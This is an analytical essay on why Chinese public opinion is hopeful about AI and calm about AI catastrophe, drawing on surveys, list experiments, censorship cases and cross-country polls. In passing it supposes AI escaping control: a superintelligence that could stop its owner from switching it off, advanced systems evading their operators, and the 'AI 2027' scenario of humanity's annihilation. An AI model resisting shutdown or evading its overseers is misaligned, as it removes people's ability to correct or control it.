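The Chinese studies of identification with humanity suggest a way to separate these possibilities. Researchers could ask the same people every month what they have watched and read, and how likely they think it is that AI will escape human control. If stories cause fear, people should become more worried in the months after they watch a film about a rogue machine. If fear comes first, people who are already worried should be more likely to seek out such films. The researchers should also record news about AI, since a real accident could both frighten people and lead them to watch these films.

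## Does the experience of rapid development explain the optimism?

Rapid development probably explains some of the hope that people in China have for AI products, because new technology has improved life for most of them within living memory. It explains much less about their attitudes to catastrophe, since someone can believe both that China must not fall behind in AI and that AI might kill everyone. Some of the apparent hope may be anxiety, because many people learned to fear being left behind in the decades when they grew richer.

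### From a clock to a smartphone

In *The Clock and the Rocket*, Afra Wang writes that her grandmother, who lived in Shandong province in the 1980s, wanted a clock so that her children would know when to go to school. She sewed her money into her jacket lining to hide it from thieves, walked five hours to the railway station and rode another three hours into the city. By 2025 she had a smartphone and had not used cash for three years. In another newsletter, which The New York Times quoted, Wang wrote that AI looks like "the next turn of a wheel that has only ever spun forward".

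Nicholas Bequelin writes in The Ideas Letter that China's economy grew about a hundredfold, and output per person nearly fiftyfold, between the late 1970s and the early 2020s. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and about 50,000 kilometres in 2025. Many people went from cash to phone payments without ever owning a bank card.

If each new technology of the past forty years made life easier, it is reasonable to expect that the next one will too. This reasoning is more convincing for a medical chatbot that shortens hospital waits than for superintelligence, which, unlike a clock or a railway, might be able to stop its owner from switching it off.

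Wang calls her essay "vibe writing" and says she did not mean it as a thoughtful analysis of techno-optimism. She reports that her grandmother is addicted to online shopping but does not say what her grandmother thinks of AI.

China's progress has not always been steady, either. In 1957 Mao promised to overtake Britain, and the campaigns of the following two decades led to tens of millions of deaths. Selina Xu, also writing in The Ideas Letter, describes meeting successful technology entrepreneurs who remembered hunger and eating meat once a year. Their greatest fear about AI was that it might return society to poverty and chaos if China adopted it too slowly or too fast. People who lived through both the famine and the boom could reasonably have learned to fear grand plans for progress as well as to welcome new technology.

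### The nation that fell behind

Developmentalism also has a national version, in which technology saves the country from foreign domination. Kang Youwei, a reformer who fled into exile after a palace coup in 1898, was one of its early advocates. After travelling widely in Asia, Europe and the United States, he concluded that China's weakness "has nothing to do with philosophy", whereas many of his contemporaries blamed Chinese culture for the country's defeats. In *Saving the Nation Through Material Means*, he proposed that the state send students abroad to study industry, machinery and weapons, above all for the navy, and that they teach others when they returned.

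Deng Xiaoping came to a similar view after taking power in 1978. His programme aimed to modernise agriculture, industry, defence, and science and technology. He treated the last as the driver of the other three and called technology a "productive force" in its own right, according to Bequelin in The Ideas Letter.

The saying that "the backward get beaten" is a Soviet slogan about industrialisation, which Stalin used in 1931 and Mao adapted in 1956. Chinese schoolchildren now learn it in lessons on the Opium Wars. After seventy years it can be part of Chinese culture, but it owes little to Confucius or Laozi.

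Wang's essay illustrates how such a lesson can shape a life with the example of Tsien Hsue-shen, who studied steam locomotives in Shanghai and later founded China's missile programme. In 1932 he saw Japanese warplanes over the city, where their bombs destroyed factories, universities and hospitals. Frightened by a powerful machine in someone else's hands, he switched to studying aircraft.

The national version therefore gives people a different catastrophe to worry about instead of making them calm. In that catastrophe, foreigners have better technology and China cannot defend itself. This worry can explain why someone in China would oppose a pause in AI development, especially one that Americans proposed.

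### Zilan Qian's "last bus"

Zilan Qian's essay in Asterisk challenges the assumption that enthusiasm for AI products comes from good experiences. Qian argues that for many people in China the formative experience was losing a job, or watching others lose theirs. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the late 1990s the government let many loss-making state enterprises shrink, merge or collapse. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999.
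2. The workers could not stop this. Officials, and even sympathetic writers, described it as a law of history.
3. Other people grew rich at the same time, so it was easy to conclude that those who failed had been lazy or unskilled.
4. People learned that the only safe response to a great change is to join it early. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this fear of missing out for good a "last bus" mentality.
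5. Many people now see AI as such a change. When they tell a pollster that it is beneficial, they may mean that they cannot afford to miss it.

The events in the first three steps were real and severe. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. Many also lost their social world, because the work unit (*danwei*, 单位) had provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare, and sometimes arranged dates. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta, near Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Villagers in the north-east told Xiang that they looked down on neighbours who had failed to find well-paid work overseas.

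The first of the later "buses" Qian lists was English, around 2000, when tens of thousands of people gathered in stadiums to scream English phrases. In the late 2010s it was computer programming. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for elementary courses on AI. In 2026 thousands of people, including retirees and housewives, queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones. The rush continued despite official warnings that the program was a security risk.

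The argument makes sense of behaviour that otherwise looks contradictory. Qian cites polling in which 95% of people were willing to accept AI and 49% believed that it would replace jobs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% were willing to accept a technology they expected to take jobs. PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* describes Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu who has been helping to train an AI model to translate. This has brought Du more work for now, although pay in the trade has fallen by more than half. Du has adapted to AI, but this does not show enthusiasm for it.

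### What the queues do not prove

The fourth and fifth steps are conjecture. Qian offers no survey showing that people whose families suffered in the 1990s are keener on AI than others, or more anxious about it. The 250,000 people who bought courses were only about one in 5,600 of the population. Some of them may have been curious, and some of the people in the OpenClaw queues may simply have wanted help installing the program. Qian acknowledges that Americans also sell AI classes and try each new product, and that observers would call this hype if they saw it in the United States.

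Xiang is more cautious about the metaphor than Qian. In the Sixth Tone interview *How One Obscure Word Captures Urban China’s Unhappiness*, he agreed that the last bus mentality existed in every class, but added that "the last bus has already passed", and later called the metaphor crude. He thought poorer people still hoped to rise, while the middle and upper classes were more afraid of losing what they had. He was talking about schools, jobs and social status, not AI. Qian's extension to AI is plausible, but it assumes people believe a new opportunity has come.

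The scholar Lyu Xinyu, one of Qian's own sources, compared Tiexi's decline with those of the American Midwest and Germany's Ruhr. The comparison raises a harder problem, because if mass layoffs were enough to make people rush towards the next technology, Americans from old steel towns should be doing the same. Qian answers that Americans who call for regulation or a pause still think they can steer the change, whereas Chinese workers in the 1990s had no such option. This is a good answer, but it means the lack of any way to resist matters more than the layoffs themselves. People in China still have few ways to resist, so their present circumstances might produce the same behaviour even if they had forgotten the 1990s.

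The most direct evidence gives the argument only modest support. Huanqiu's *Z世代AI使用报告* ("Report on Generation Z's use of AI") summarises a 2025 survey of young people by the social app Soul's research institute. In the survey, 13.5% were often anxious about AI and another 23.2% were occasionally anxious. Of these anxious respondents, 33%, or about 12% of the whole sample, worried that AI was developing too fast for them to keep up. Misinformation and privacy were each slightly more common worries. People with the last bus mentality might not call it anxiety, so the true share could be higher, but this survey does not suggest that fear of missing out drives most young people's views.

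A better question would be how people would feel if AI disappeared for everybody tomorrow. Enthusiasts would be sorry, while people who only feared falling behind would be relieved, because their rivals would have lost it too. The closest evidence comes from Corvino and Li's students, 80% of whom thought AI would do more good than harm and 35% of whom supported a worldwide pause. If everyone answered both questions, at least 15% held both views. Those students may have wanted a break from the competition, or more time for safety research.

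### Is this culture or recent history?

The last bus mentality is hard to classify as either culture or recent history. It began as a response to circumstances, but parents may now teach it to children who never saw a state factory close.

Xiang also finds a Confucian element in the fierce competition in China. Confucian culture holds that nobody should be left behind, and he thinks this encourages everyone to pursue the same goals. But he points out that Japan, which shares much of this heritage, has many people with little desire to get ahead. He describes China as having a Confucian foundation with "extremely liberal market competition mixed in". Confucianism might therefore explain why people pursue the same goals, but not why they began competing for them in the 1990s.

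Institutions may also maintain the sense of hurry. Wang and Ye (2026), in *The Quotidian and the Utopian of Techno-Modernity*, study everyday media in Shenzhen and argue that these media align individuals' ideas of the future with those of companies and the nation. In their view, the alliance of state and capital has made the political question of who benefits from this speed look like a fact about time. If they are right, the mood depends on messages people receive now as well as on what happened to their parents.

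Slower growth should help distinguish between these accounts. If optimism comes from personal gains, it should fade when the gains stop. If it comes from an inherited lesson about backwardness, it should last longer. If the apparent optimism is actually fear of being left behind, people should keep adopting AI but become more anxious.

Growth has already slowed, and Xiang thinks the mood has changed with it. He told Liu (2026), in *Xiang Biao on a Society at the Edge*, that people work at least as hard as his generation did, but that "effort driven by hope has become effort driven by fear". Yet in the Ipsos polls, Chinese optimism about AI products was higher in 2025 than in 2022. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which rising incomes produce the optimism. The "last bus" version fits better, but AI products also improved enormously in those years, and people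 may have put more hope in AI because property and other sources of wealth were doing badly.

A pop song gives a small illustration of the change. In 1999 the singer Pu Shu released "New Boy", in which he promised a future without suffering and mentioned Windows 98. In January 2026 state media remade it as "New Bot", about AI and robots. According to Qian, the remake was not a hit, and listeners left comments under the original lamenting that such an optimistic era would never return. One unsuccessful song is weak evidence, and listeners may just have preferred the original.

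Xu calls China a nation of "reluctant but pragmatic techno-optimists" and is unsure whether this optimism would survive large layoffs at technology companies in the next year or two. If layoffs could end it that quickly, it would be more a judgement about current events than a cultural inheritance.

### Differences within China

If development explains the optimism, people who experienced it differently should feel differently about AI. The three accounts predict different patterns:

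| Groups to compare | Personal gains | Lesson about backwardness | Fear of missing the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and young | The old are more hopeful | Little difference, since both have heard the lesson | Both adopt AI, but the young, who are competing for jobs, are more anxious |
| Pearl River Delta and north-east | The Delta is more hopeful | Little difference | The north-east is as keen to adopt AI, but more anxious |
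| People whose prospects are rising and falling | The first group is more hopeful | Little difference | The second group adopts AI mainly out of fear |

In September 2025 the Tencent Research Institute surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese internet users and found that younger respondents reported more anxiety about their occupations, according to ChinaTalk. This fits the account based on personal gains, because older people remember scarcity. It also fits the "last bus" explanation. A simpler explanation is that young people have their whole careers ahead of them, while pensioners have no jobs to lose to AI. Young people were also the most worried in YouGov's American poll, though about extinction rather than work, and they had not lived through anything like China's growth.

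Other results suggest that young people are fairly relaxed. Sixth Tone's *Young Chinese Have Almost No Concerns About AI, Survey Finds* describes them as "strikingly unfazed" and more interested in making money with the technology. Nearly two-thirds of Soul's respondents were not very anxious or not anxious at all. These surveys need not contradict Tencent's, since people can worry about their jobs without feeling anxious about AI in general.

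Most of the students in Corvino and Li's study were probably too young to remember the scarcity of the 1980s or the layoffs of the 1990s, but they were still very hopeful about AI. Optimism therefore does not require personal memory of those decades. The students had seen phone payments and high-speed trains spread, though, and as elite students they could expect to do well. Corvino and Li also found that the women were less optimistic than the men. Both groups had grown up during the same boom, so the boom alone cannot explain that difference.

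Academic studies have not settled the matter. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compared Germany and China, found no significant link between age and attitudes among its 60 Chinese participants, most of whom had university degrees. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of attitudes in the north-east and the Pearl River Delta, which would be a good test of Qian's argument. There are only impressions from other places. A student who did field research in Guizhou, a poorer province with many new data centres, told ChinaTalk that local people were neither hostile nor proud. They said the centres had "pretty much no impact to ordinary people like us", since outsiders took the technical jobs. The technology writer Wang Hanyang, speaking to ChinaTalk from a town in rural Yunnan that had recently gained a highway,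 said that Chinese people truly believe technology is good, but he was describing people in China generally, not the town's residents. The answers from Guizhou suggest that people care little about technology that brings them nothing they can use, which would be true in most countries.

Xiang thinks the unhappiest people in China are the educated children of well-off urban families, though he admits that nobody can measure this objectively. Their parents invested heavily in their education, and they expected to move smoothly into middle-class jobs that no longer exist. They live more comfortably than most people their age, so if Xiang is right, hope depends on whether life is improving as people expected rather than on how good it already is.

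The kind of work people do may matter more than their family history. ChinaTalk estimates that 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that require them to be physically present, such as farming, building or delivering food, compared with 47% in the United States. These workers have little immediate reason to fear chatbots, but professionals have more. The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of about 11,800 professionals by a Beijing business school, 85.5% indicated that they might lose their jobs to AI within three years. China could therefore be calmer than the United States about job losses simply because a smaller share of its workers have desk jobs.

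Foreigners may also get a misleading impression from the Chinese people they meet. Wang Hanyang complained that those who talk about China with American technology leaders are mostly people in their thirties and forties who experienced the boom and studied abroad. He said they "don't represent China in the slightest".

### From useful products to human extinction

The evidence about development covers products, jobs and national strength. Extinction and loss of control were not among the four leading worries in Soul's survey. Developmentalism can explain calm about catastrophe only with a further step in the argument, and there are two plausible ones.

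The first is that experience makes AI seem ordinary. Xu writes that in China "AI feels normal", much like the web browser and the smartphone. Dan Wang (2025), in *2025 letter*, observes that Chinese company founders mostly talk about AI as a technology to harness rather than a power that might threaten everyone. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool has no reason to fear that it will wipe out humanity. This could be an important source of calm, but it would last only as long as AI seemed like a tool. A serious accident with an AI agent could change people's minds even if their incomes kept rising.

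The second is that falling behind seems worse than going ahead. This can explain why people support AI development, but not why they would be unafraid of it. It fits the answers of the many respondents in Zeng and Sun's survey who wanted strong AI even though they thought it endangered human existence. They could have reasoned that somebody will build strong AI, that a country without it will be at the mercy of a country with it, and that China had better build it too. Many American supporters of faster AI development reason the same way about China.

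Faith in technology and fear of extinction coexist in San Francisco. At parties there, people told Dan Wang that AI would solve the problems of manufacturing and climate change. Yet by his account, Silicon Valley's most-read essay of 2025 was "AI 2027", in which a superintelligence annihilates humanity with biological weapons. Many of the loudest warnings about AI come from the Californians who build it, which suggests that optimism about technology is not enough to make people calm about AI catastrophe.

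## How far do state promotion and limits on speech shape what people say?

The Chinese state promotes AI heavily and allows little organised opposition to it. This helps explain why China has no public movement against AI catastrophe, but it probably accounts for only part of the hopeful answers in polls. People complain openly about AI and jobs, and arbitrators and judges have sided with some of them.

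### What promotion can do

*Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (State Council, August 2025) sets out China's plan to bring AI into nearly every part of the economy and daily life. It aims for a new generation of smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are for devices and agents, although The New York Times described them as shares of Chinese society. The devices include phones, cars and household appliances, so people could help to meet the targets just by replacing an old phone.

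The plan recommends AI for teaching, medical diagnosis, elderly care and even "emotional comfort and companionship". In a few cautious lines, it also directs officials to keep the technology "safe, reliable, and controllable" and to use AI to assess risks to employment. A later plan, translated by CSET as the *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, extends the effort to schools and universities.

None of this shows that promotion changes anyone's mind. The closest evidence concerns another technology, the social credit system, a set of mostly local schemes that reward and punish citizens for their "trustworthiness". Surveys find that almost 80% of people in China support it. *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes a 2019 experiment in which Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao divided 750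 students at three universities into four groups. One group read that the system could punish a drunk driver who caused an accident, and another read that it could punish a citizen who criticised the government. A third group read both statements, and the fourth read neither.

Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the punishment of critics lowered it by about 0.9 points, or 12%, while the story about the drunk driver did not raise it. The fall was larger among students who had heard of the system only from state media. That makes sense, because 2.8% of the 646 state media reports the researchers examined were negative, and only one contained a sentence about possible political repression.

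So some of the support was sincere but poorly informed, and the state produced it by withholding information, since extra praise had no effect. If the same is true of AI, people who have heard little about its harms will sincerely give pollsters positive answers. The parallel is weaker for catastrophe, because official media have begun to warn about loss of control over AI.

### Two car crashes

The clearest examples of censorship about AI involve self-driving cars. On 26 April 2024 an Aito car with an assisted driving system hit a road maintenance vehicle on a highway in Shanxi province. According to The Star's *How safe are driverless cars in China?* (2024), a woman who said the crash had killed her husband, brother and son posted videos and pleaded for an investigation. Her posts soon disappeared, and so did a business news outlet's long article questioning the safety of such systems.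 National state media ignored the crash for nine days, then published a statement in which the carmaker denied responsibility.

Eleven months later a Xiaomi car crashed in Anhui province and killed three university students. This time the news spread widely, and even the state-run Global Times covered the argument, in *Fatal highway accident sparks smart driving safety debate on social media*. In July state television broadcast tests of 36 car models. Slightly fewer than half could safely avoid a crash near a construction site at night. According to Oman Observer's *China delays production of self-driving cars* (2025), by December regulators had approved only two of nine carmakers' plans for more automated cars, and only for limited use on a few stretches of road.

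Semafor's *China dials back robocar ambitions after deadly crash* (2025) says news of the crash "evaded Beijing's censors", though officials may have decided to let it through. Either way, the public reaction suggests that the earlier quiet was poor evidence that people were calm. Many had probably not heard about the earlier accidents, and those who had could not easily discuss them.

Officials can also discourage a worry without deleting it. When drivers protested against robotaxis, the state news agency Xinhua likened critics of automation to a sock knitter who smashes a knitting machine, ChinaTalk reports. In autumn 2025 the internet regulator went further and began a two-month campaign against content that "maliciously incites" pessimism and anxiety. Several popular influencers lost their accounts during the campaign, though China Digital Times notes that the reasons for the bans were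 unclear. The regulator's list of targets included "spreading fear and anxiety", Egypt Independent reported. A shorter campaign in February 2026 again covered "negative sentiments" (Jiang, 2026, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*).

These campaigns did not specifically target fear of AI. In the New York Times article *Cheer up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics*, David Bandurski of the China Media Project, a research group, said that leaders worry economic gloom might spread. But rules this vague could easily deter a blogger from writing that AI will leave a generation without work, or without a future.

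### Parents who trust the toys

Some people are calm because they think the government has dealt with the danger, not because they are hiding a fear. Parents told The New York Times that they were comfortable letting their children use AI toys and educational tools because they believed the government would not let the models produce anything harmful. This belief may be quite common, since most Chinese respondents in the Melbourne survey considered existing safeguards sufficient.

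The interviewees expressed their trust before the government had issued special rules for AI that imitates human personality. The newspaper published the interviews in March 2026, and the rules, which include strict safeguards for minors, came out in April, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). Yicai Global's *China to Promote AI Toys, Hike Safety Standards to Protect Kids* reports that the industry ministry is promoting AI toys while promising that it "will draw up" safety standards for them. Earlier, Shanghai officials had intervened against Dream Island, an app that offers AI companions, only after its bots had produced sexualised content harmful to minors.

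China has extensive controls on what chatbots can produce, so the parents' assumption has some basis. But it doesn't apply as well to loss of control, because a filter that stops a toy from saying something obscene would not stop an advanced system from evading its operators.

### How to find opinions that people hide

People may also say something they don't believe, in public or to a pollster, because their real view seems risky to share. This is called **preference falsification**. Researchers look for it with list experiments, which estimate how common a sensitive opinion is without revealing which respondents hold it.

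In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 adults in China online between April and June 2018. They showed one randomly chosen group a list of neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police, and asked each person how many of the four they trusted, but not which ones. Another group saw the same list with the central government added.

Suppose the first group trusts 2.00 items on average and the second 2.77. (These averages are invented, but the difference is close to the real result.) People were assigned their lists at random, so the two groups should trust the first four items about equally. The extra 0.77 must come from the fifth item, which means that about 77% of people trust the central government. Yet nobody can tell whether someone who answered "three" was counting the government. Only an answer of "none" or "all five" would reveal a person's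 view, and those answers are rare because the list includes both neighbours and drug users.

Nicholson and Huang also asked people directly, and compared the results:

| Opinion | Direct question (%) | List experiment (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the central government | 90.4 | 76.7 | 13.7 |
| Trusts the local government | 72.3 | 67.0 | 5.3 |
| Supports removing the presidential term limit | 59.6 | 37.0 | 22.6 |

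The last row concerns the March 2018 change that allowed Xi Jinping to stay in office indefinitely, and excludes people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question. The estimates are imprecise, and other researchers' estimates differ. The earlier list experiments that Nicholson and Huang cite found gaps of 4, 25 and 28 points for trust or confidence in the national leadership.

Fear is probably the main cause of these gaps, but politeness may also play a part for some people. Those who generally adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, though this was not true for local government or the term limit.

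### Would people lie about AI?

There seems to be no published list experiment on fear of AI in China, so the political results are only a rough guide. The gap between direct and list answers varied a great deal with the sensitivity of the question, and an opinion about a shopping assistant is probably less sensitive than one about Xi's term of office. But enthusiasm for AI is national policy, so respondents are still likely to exaggerate theirs somewhat.

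Much of the optimism about AI in China would remain even if survey respondents exaggerated it heavily. In the Melbourne survey, 69% of Chinese respondents put AI's benefits above its risks. If that figure were inflated by as much as trust in the central government was in Nicholson and Huang's survey, the true share would be about 55%. It would be 46% using the gap for the term limit, and 41% using the largest gap they cite. All three are above the American figure of 35%, assuming Americans answered honestly.

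The smaller gap in fear of extinction is less certain. If the students Corvino and Li surveyed had hidden this fear as much as people hid their opposition to removing the term limit, the true share who saw a threat would be about 40% instead of 17%, and the gap with Americans would almost disappear.

The students seem unlikely to have hidden a fear of extinction, because expressing one was not obviously forbidden in April 2024. Xi's initiative on AI governance had called for human control six months earlier. When choosing among AI's risks, the students most often put surveillance and loss of privacy first, which is arguably a more awkward subject for the government. Students willing to choose that had little reason to conceal a fear of rogue machines.

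People may also decline to answer survey questions without meaning to hide their views. A review of earlier research in *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) found that less educated people in China were more likely to refuse sensitive questions, perhaps because they did not understand them, while those with higher incomes or more education were more likely to misreport their views.

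Li and colleagues also warn that such misreporting can create false patterns. When asked directly, people who benefited from social welfare programmes reported more trust in local officials, but in a list experiment the link disappeared or even reversed. Researchers who find that richer or better-educated people in China are more hopeful about AI should therefore check whether those people are just more careful about what they tell pollsters.

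### Worry about jobs gets a hearing

The state does not silence every complaint about AI, and people express worry about jobs publicly. The state-run *People's Daily* reported in 2025 that 71.59% of the young people it surveyed were concerned about good jobs and the impact of AI, according to ChinaTalk. Khaleej Times' *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace and passengers* reports that robotaxis rose to the top of social media searches in July 2024, with hashtags including "Are driverless cars stealing taxi drivers' livelihoods?" China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers by then, up from 4.4 million two years before, and many had taken up the work as a last resort.

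State media softened their tone as the frustration continued, increasingly treating anxiety about automation as a legitimate problem for the government. The official line became that businesses should adopt AI but help workers retrain or keep their jobs. *Workers' Daily*, the newspaper of the official trade union federation, ran a four-part series on protecting workers' rights.

Two dismissal cases went in the workers' favour. The first concerned a worker who had collected map data by hand for a Beijing employer since 2009. In early 2024 the employer switched to automated collection with AI and dismissed the worker. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), Beijing's labour authorities published the case on 26 December 2025 as one of the city's ten "typical" arbitration cases of the year. Arbitrators decided the case, though people often describe the decision as a court ruling.

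The second case did reach the courts. A technology company in Hangzhou gave the work of an employee named Zhou to large language models and offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000. He refused, and the company dismissed him. Zhou won in arbitration, and the company then lost both its lawsuit and its appeal, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

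OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that the company had not shown that it was downsizing or in difficulty, or that it had become ["impossible to continue the employment contract"]. In a separate statement, the court said that companies cannot unilaterally dismiss staff or cut their pay because of technological progress (Fortune, 2026). Cheaper AI is therefore not by itself a lawful reason for dismissal, although an employer with other legal grounds can still dismiss staff.

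These cases are evidence that the state does not suppress all criticism of AI, but they do not show that workers can speak freely. A Chinese court ruling does not bind other courts as an American precedent can. Officials choose which cases to publicise, partly to signal the policy they want. ChinaTalk describes the result as a slow exchange in which the Party allows some complaints to surface and responds before they become destabilising. How much worry newspapers report therefore depends partly on how much the authorities are willing to allow.

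### Why nobody campaigns against extinction

Zhou had lost a salary, knew which company was responsible and could claim money under an existing law. A person who fears extinction has no such case, because the harm has not happened and no court could compensate anyone if it did.

Workers also have an official body that is supposed to represent them, the state-run union federation, which on paper has about 300 million members. The sociologist Eli Friedman told ChinaTalk that its officials have an impossible task, since they must represent workers but cannot confront management or lead a strike. When workers in Shenzhen tried to form an independent union in 2018, the government cracked down and some of them went to jail. Still, the federation has a newspaper and a reason to discuss layoffs, while members of the public who want to stop superintelligence have no comparable body.

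In the United States, people who fear an AI catastrophe can set up an organisation, raise money, publish open letters and protest outside an AI company. They can also find allies with other grievances, such as residents who oppose data centres. Chinese residents have little power to block a data centre, because the state owns urban land and villages own rural land collectively. A Chinese group that demanded an end to the race for superintelligence would also be opposing a national priority.

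Such a group might find recruits, since about a third of respondents wanted a pause in each of the two Chinese surveys that asked about one. No organisation represents their opinion. Chinese scientists who worry about catastrophe can at least advise the government privately, which most citizens cannot do.

The lack of campaigners may also make people less worried in private. Americans hear about extinction partly because organisations work to keep it in the news, as the Future of Life Institute did with its open letter. If nobody in China does the same, fewer people there will think about the danger, and those who don't think about it can truthfully tell a pollster that it does not trouble them. A list experiment would not detect this effect, because these people have no hidden opinion to reveal.

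Without campaigners, pressure to act has to come from accidents or from experts inside the system. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that regulators suspended new licences after dozens of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan in March 2026 and stranded their passengers. Regulating after an accident can work for robotaxis, which engineers can repair, but it would be too late for a permanent loss of control.

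## Which explanation survives comparison with other countries?

None of the cultural explanations fits all the countries surveyed. Confucian heritage and rapid growth both predict hope about AI fairly well, but neither predicts low worry. The explanation based on robot stories is hard to test, and Japan, the usual example, gives mixed results. Trust in a country's own safeguards fits the survey results as well as any other explanation, although people may trust the safeguards because they already like AI.

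Each explanation implies that certain other countries should resemble China:

| Explanation | Should resemble China | Should differ from China |
|---|---|---|
| Confucian heritage makes people calm | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore | India, Nigeria, the United States |
| Rapid growth makes people hopeful | India, Indonesia and other fast-growing countries | Japan, which has grown slowly since the 1990s, and the United States |
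| Stories about friendly robots make people calm | Japan | The United States |
| Trust in the authorities makes people calm | Countries where most people think AI safeguards are adequate | Countries where most people do not |

The polls that cover enough countries to test these predictions measure hope and general worry about AI in everyday life, so an explanation that fits their results may still fail to explain attitudes to catastrophe.

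### What the polls found

The newest figures come from Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026*, a survey of 32 countries. The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey covers more countries but is about two years old. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a 25-country survey by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, leaves out China, but its samples outside the United States are probably the most representative of the three. Interviewers spoke to people by telephone in Japan, South Korea and Germany, and in person in India, Indonesia and Nigeria.

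| Country | Excited about AI, % (Ipsos) | Benefits outweigh risks, % (Melbourne) | Average worry, from 1 to 5 (Melbourne) | More concerned than excited, % (Poushter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83 | 69 | 2.4 | – |
| South Korea | 74 | 49 | 3.0 | 16 |
| Singapore | 61 | 47 | 2.9 | – |
| Japan | – | 41 | 3.1 | 28 |
| India | 79 | 55 | 2.8 | 19 |
| Indonesia | 76 | – | – | 32 |
| Nigeria | – | 74 | – | 24 |
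| Germany | – | 37 | 3.2 | 29 |
| Australia | 36 | 30 | 3.0 | 49 |
| United States | – | 35 | 3.0 | 50 |

### Hopeful neighbours who worry

The figures in the third column support the cultural account. South Korea and Singapore were the two most hopeful of the 30 advanced economies in the Melbourne survey, and Japan was slightly above the average of 38%. If heritage made no difference, the chance of two of these three countries taking the top two places would be less than 1%. South Korea also had the lowest share of people who were mainly concerned among the 25 countries that Poushter and colleagues studied, and Japan had the sixth lowest.

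By a rough estimate, heritage could explain about a quarter of the 34-point gap between China and the United States. The average for advanced economies is 3 points above the American figure, and the average for emerging economies, China's group, is another 12 points higher. Japan, South Korea and Singapore average about 8 points more than advanced economies in general. If heritage adds the same 8 points in China, 11 points remain that neither income group nor heritage explains. Adding these effects together is crude, and the estimate assumes that nothing else the three countries share is responsible for the 8 points.

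The prediction fails for worry. China had the lowest average worry of the 17 countries included in both the 2022 and 2024 rounds of the Melbourne survey, while the averages in Japan, South Korea and Singapore were about the same as in the United States. Between the two rounds, worry fell slightly in China and rose in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. So whatever keeps worry low in China does not seem to have the same effect in other countries where people grew up with Confucian ideas.

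South Korea's 16% also understates concern there. It counts only people who said they were more concerned than excited, and another 61% said they were equally concerned and excited. Together, 77% of South Koreans were at least as concerned as excited, compared with 83% in Japan and 88% in the United States.

Heritage changes too slowly to explain some of the shifts in these figures. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of South Koreans who felt excited about AI rose from 57% to 75%. In Japan, the share willing to rely on AI systems fell from 43% to 21%.

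Taiwan would be a better test than any of these countries because it shares China's classics, religious traditions and main language but has a different government and a free press. Neither Pew nor the Melbourne team surveyed it. Singapore is a weaker test because about a quarter of its residents are not ethnically Chinese, and the published national figures combine all ethnic groups.

### Growth, and the problem of Nigeria

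People in fast-growing Asian countries without a mainly Confucian heritage are very excited about AI. India and Indonesia are examples, as are Thailand, where Ipsos found 77% of respondents excited, and Malaysia, where it found 71%. The previous year's results showed the same pattern, and Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* concluded that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks".

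Economic growth can also account for much of what the Confucian explanation gets right. South Korea and Singapore became rich within the lifetimes of their older residents. Japan became rich earlier and then stagnated, and it is the least hopeful of the three about AI. Memories of recent growth might explain this difference, which a shared Confucian heritage would not.

However, Nigeria was the most hopeful country in the Melbourne survey, even though its income per person has fallen since the mid-2010s. Poland has grown quickly since the end of communism, but only 42% of Poles put AI's benefits above its risks. In India that share fell from 72% to 55% in two years while the economy kept growing. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness about AI rose faster in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country in the Ipsos survey.

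The Melbourne researchers suggest a different reason, which fits Nigeria better. AI may offer more to people who lack other services, such as those who live far from a doctor. On this view, people are hopeful because they need these services, whatever has happened to their incomes.

People can also be excited and nervous about AI at the same time, so India's 79% excitement figure is not a sign of calm. Ipsos found that 63% of Indians and 61% of Thais were nervous about AI, which means many people in both countries must have felt both.

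Online samples over-represent educated people in India as well as in China. In the Melbourne sample for India, 87% of respondents had a university education. In the Pew survey by Poushter and colleagues, which interviewed Indians in person, fewer than half had heard even a little about AI, and about a quarter gave no answer to the question about concern. So some of India's apparent calm comes from unfamiliarity with AI. Indonesia ranked near the top for excitement in the Ipsos results but close to the middle for concern in the Pew survey, where 32% of Indonesians were more concerned than excited, against a median of 34% across countries.

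### Japan's friendly robots

Japan is the standard example of a country whose stories and religion have made people fond of machines. In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) mention Astro Boy, a comic and cartoon android who fights evil and saves lives. They put more weight on Shinto, in which *kami*, or divinity, can live in mountains, seas and flowers. More than 80% of people in Japan take part in some Shinto practice. The argument is that someone who thanks the house on coming home will not find it strange to share the world with a robot.

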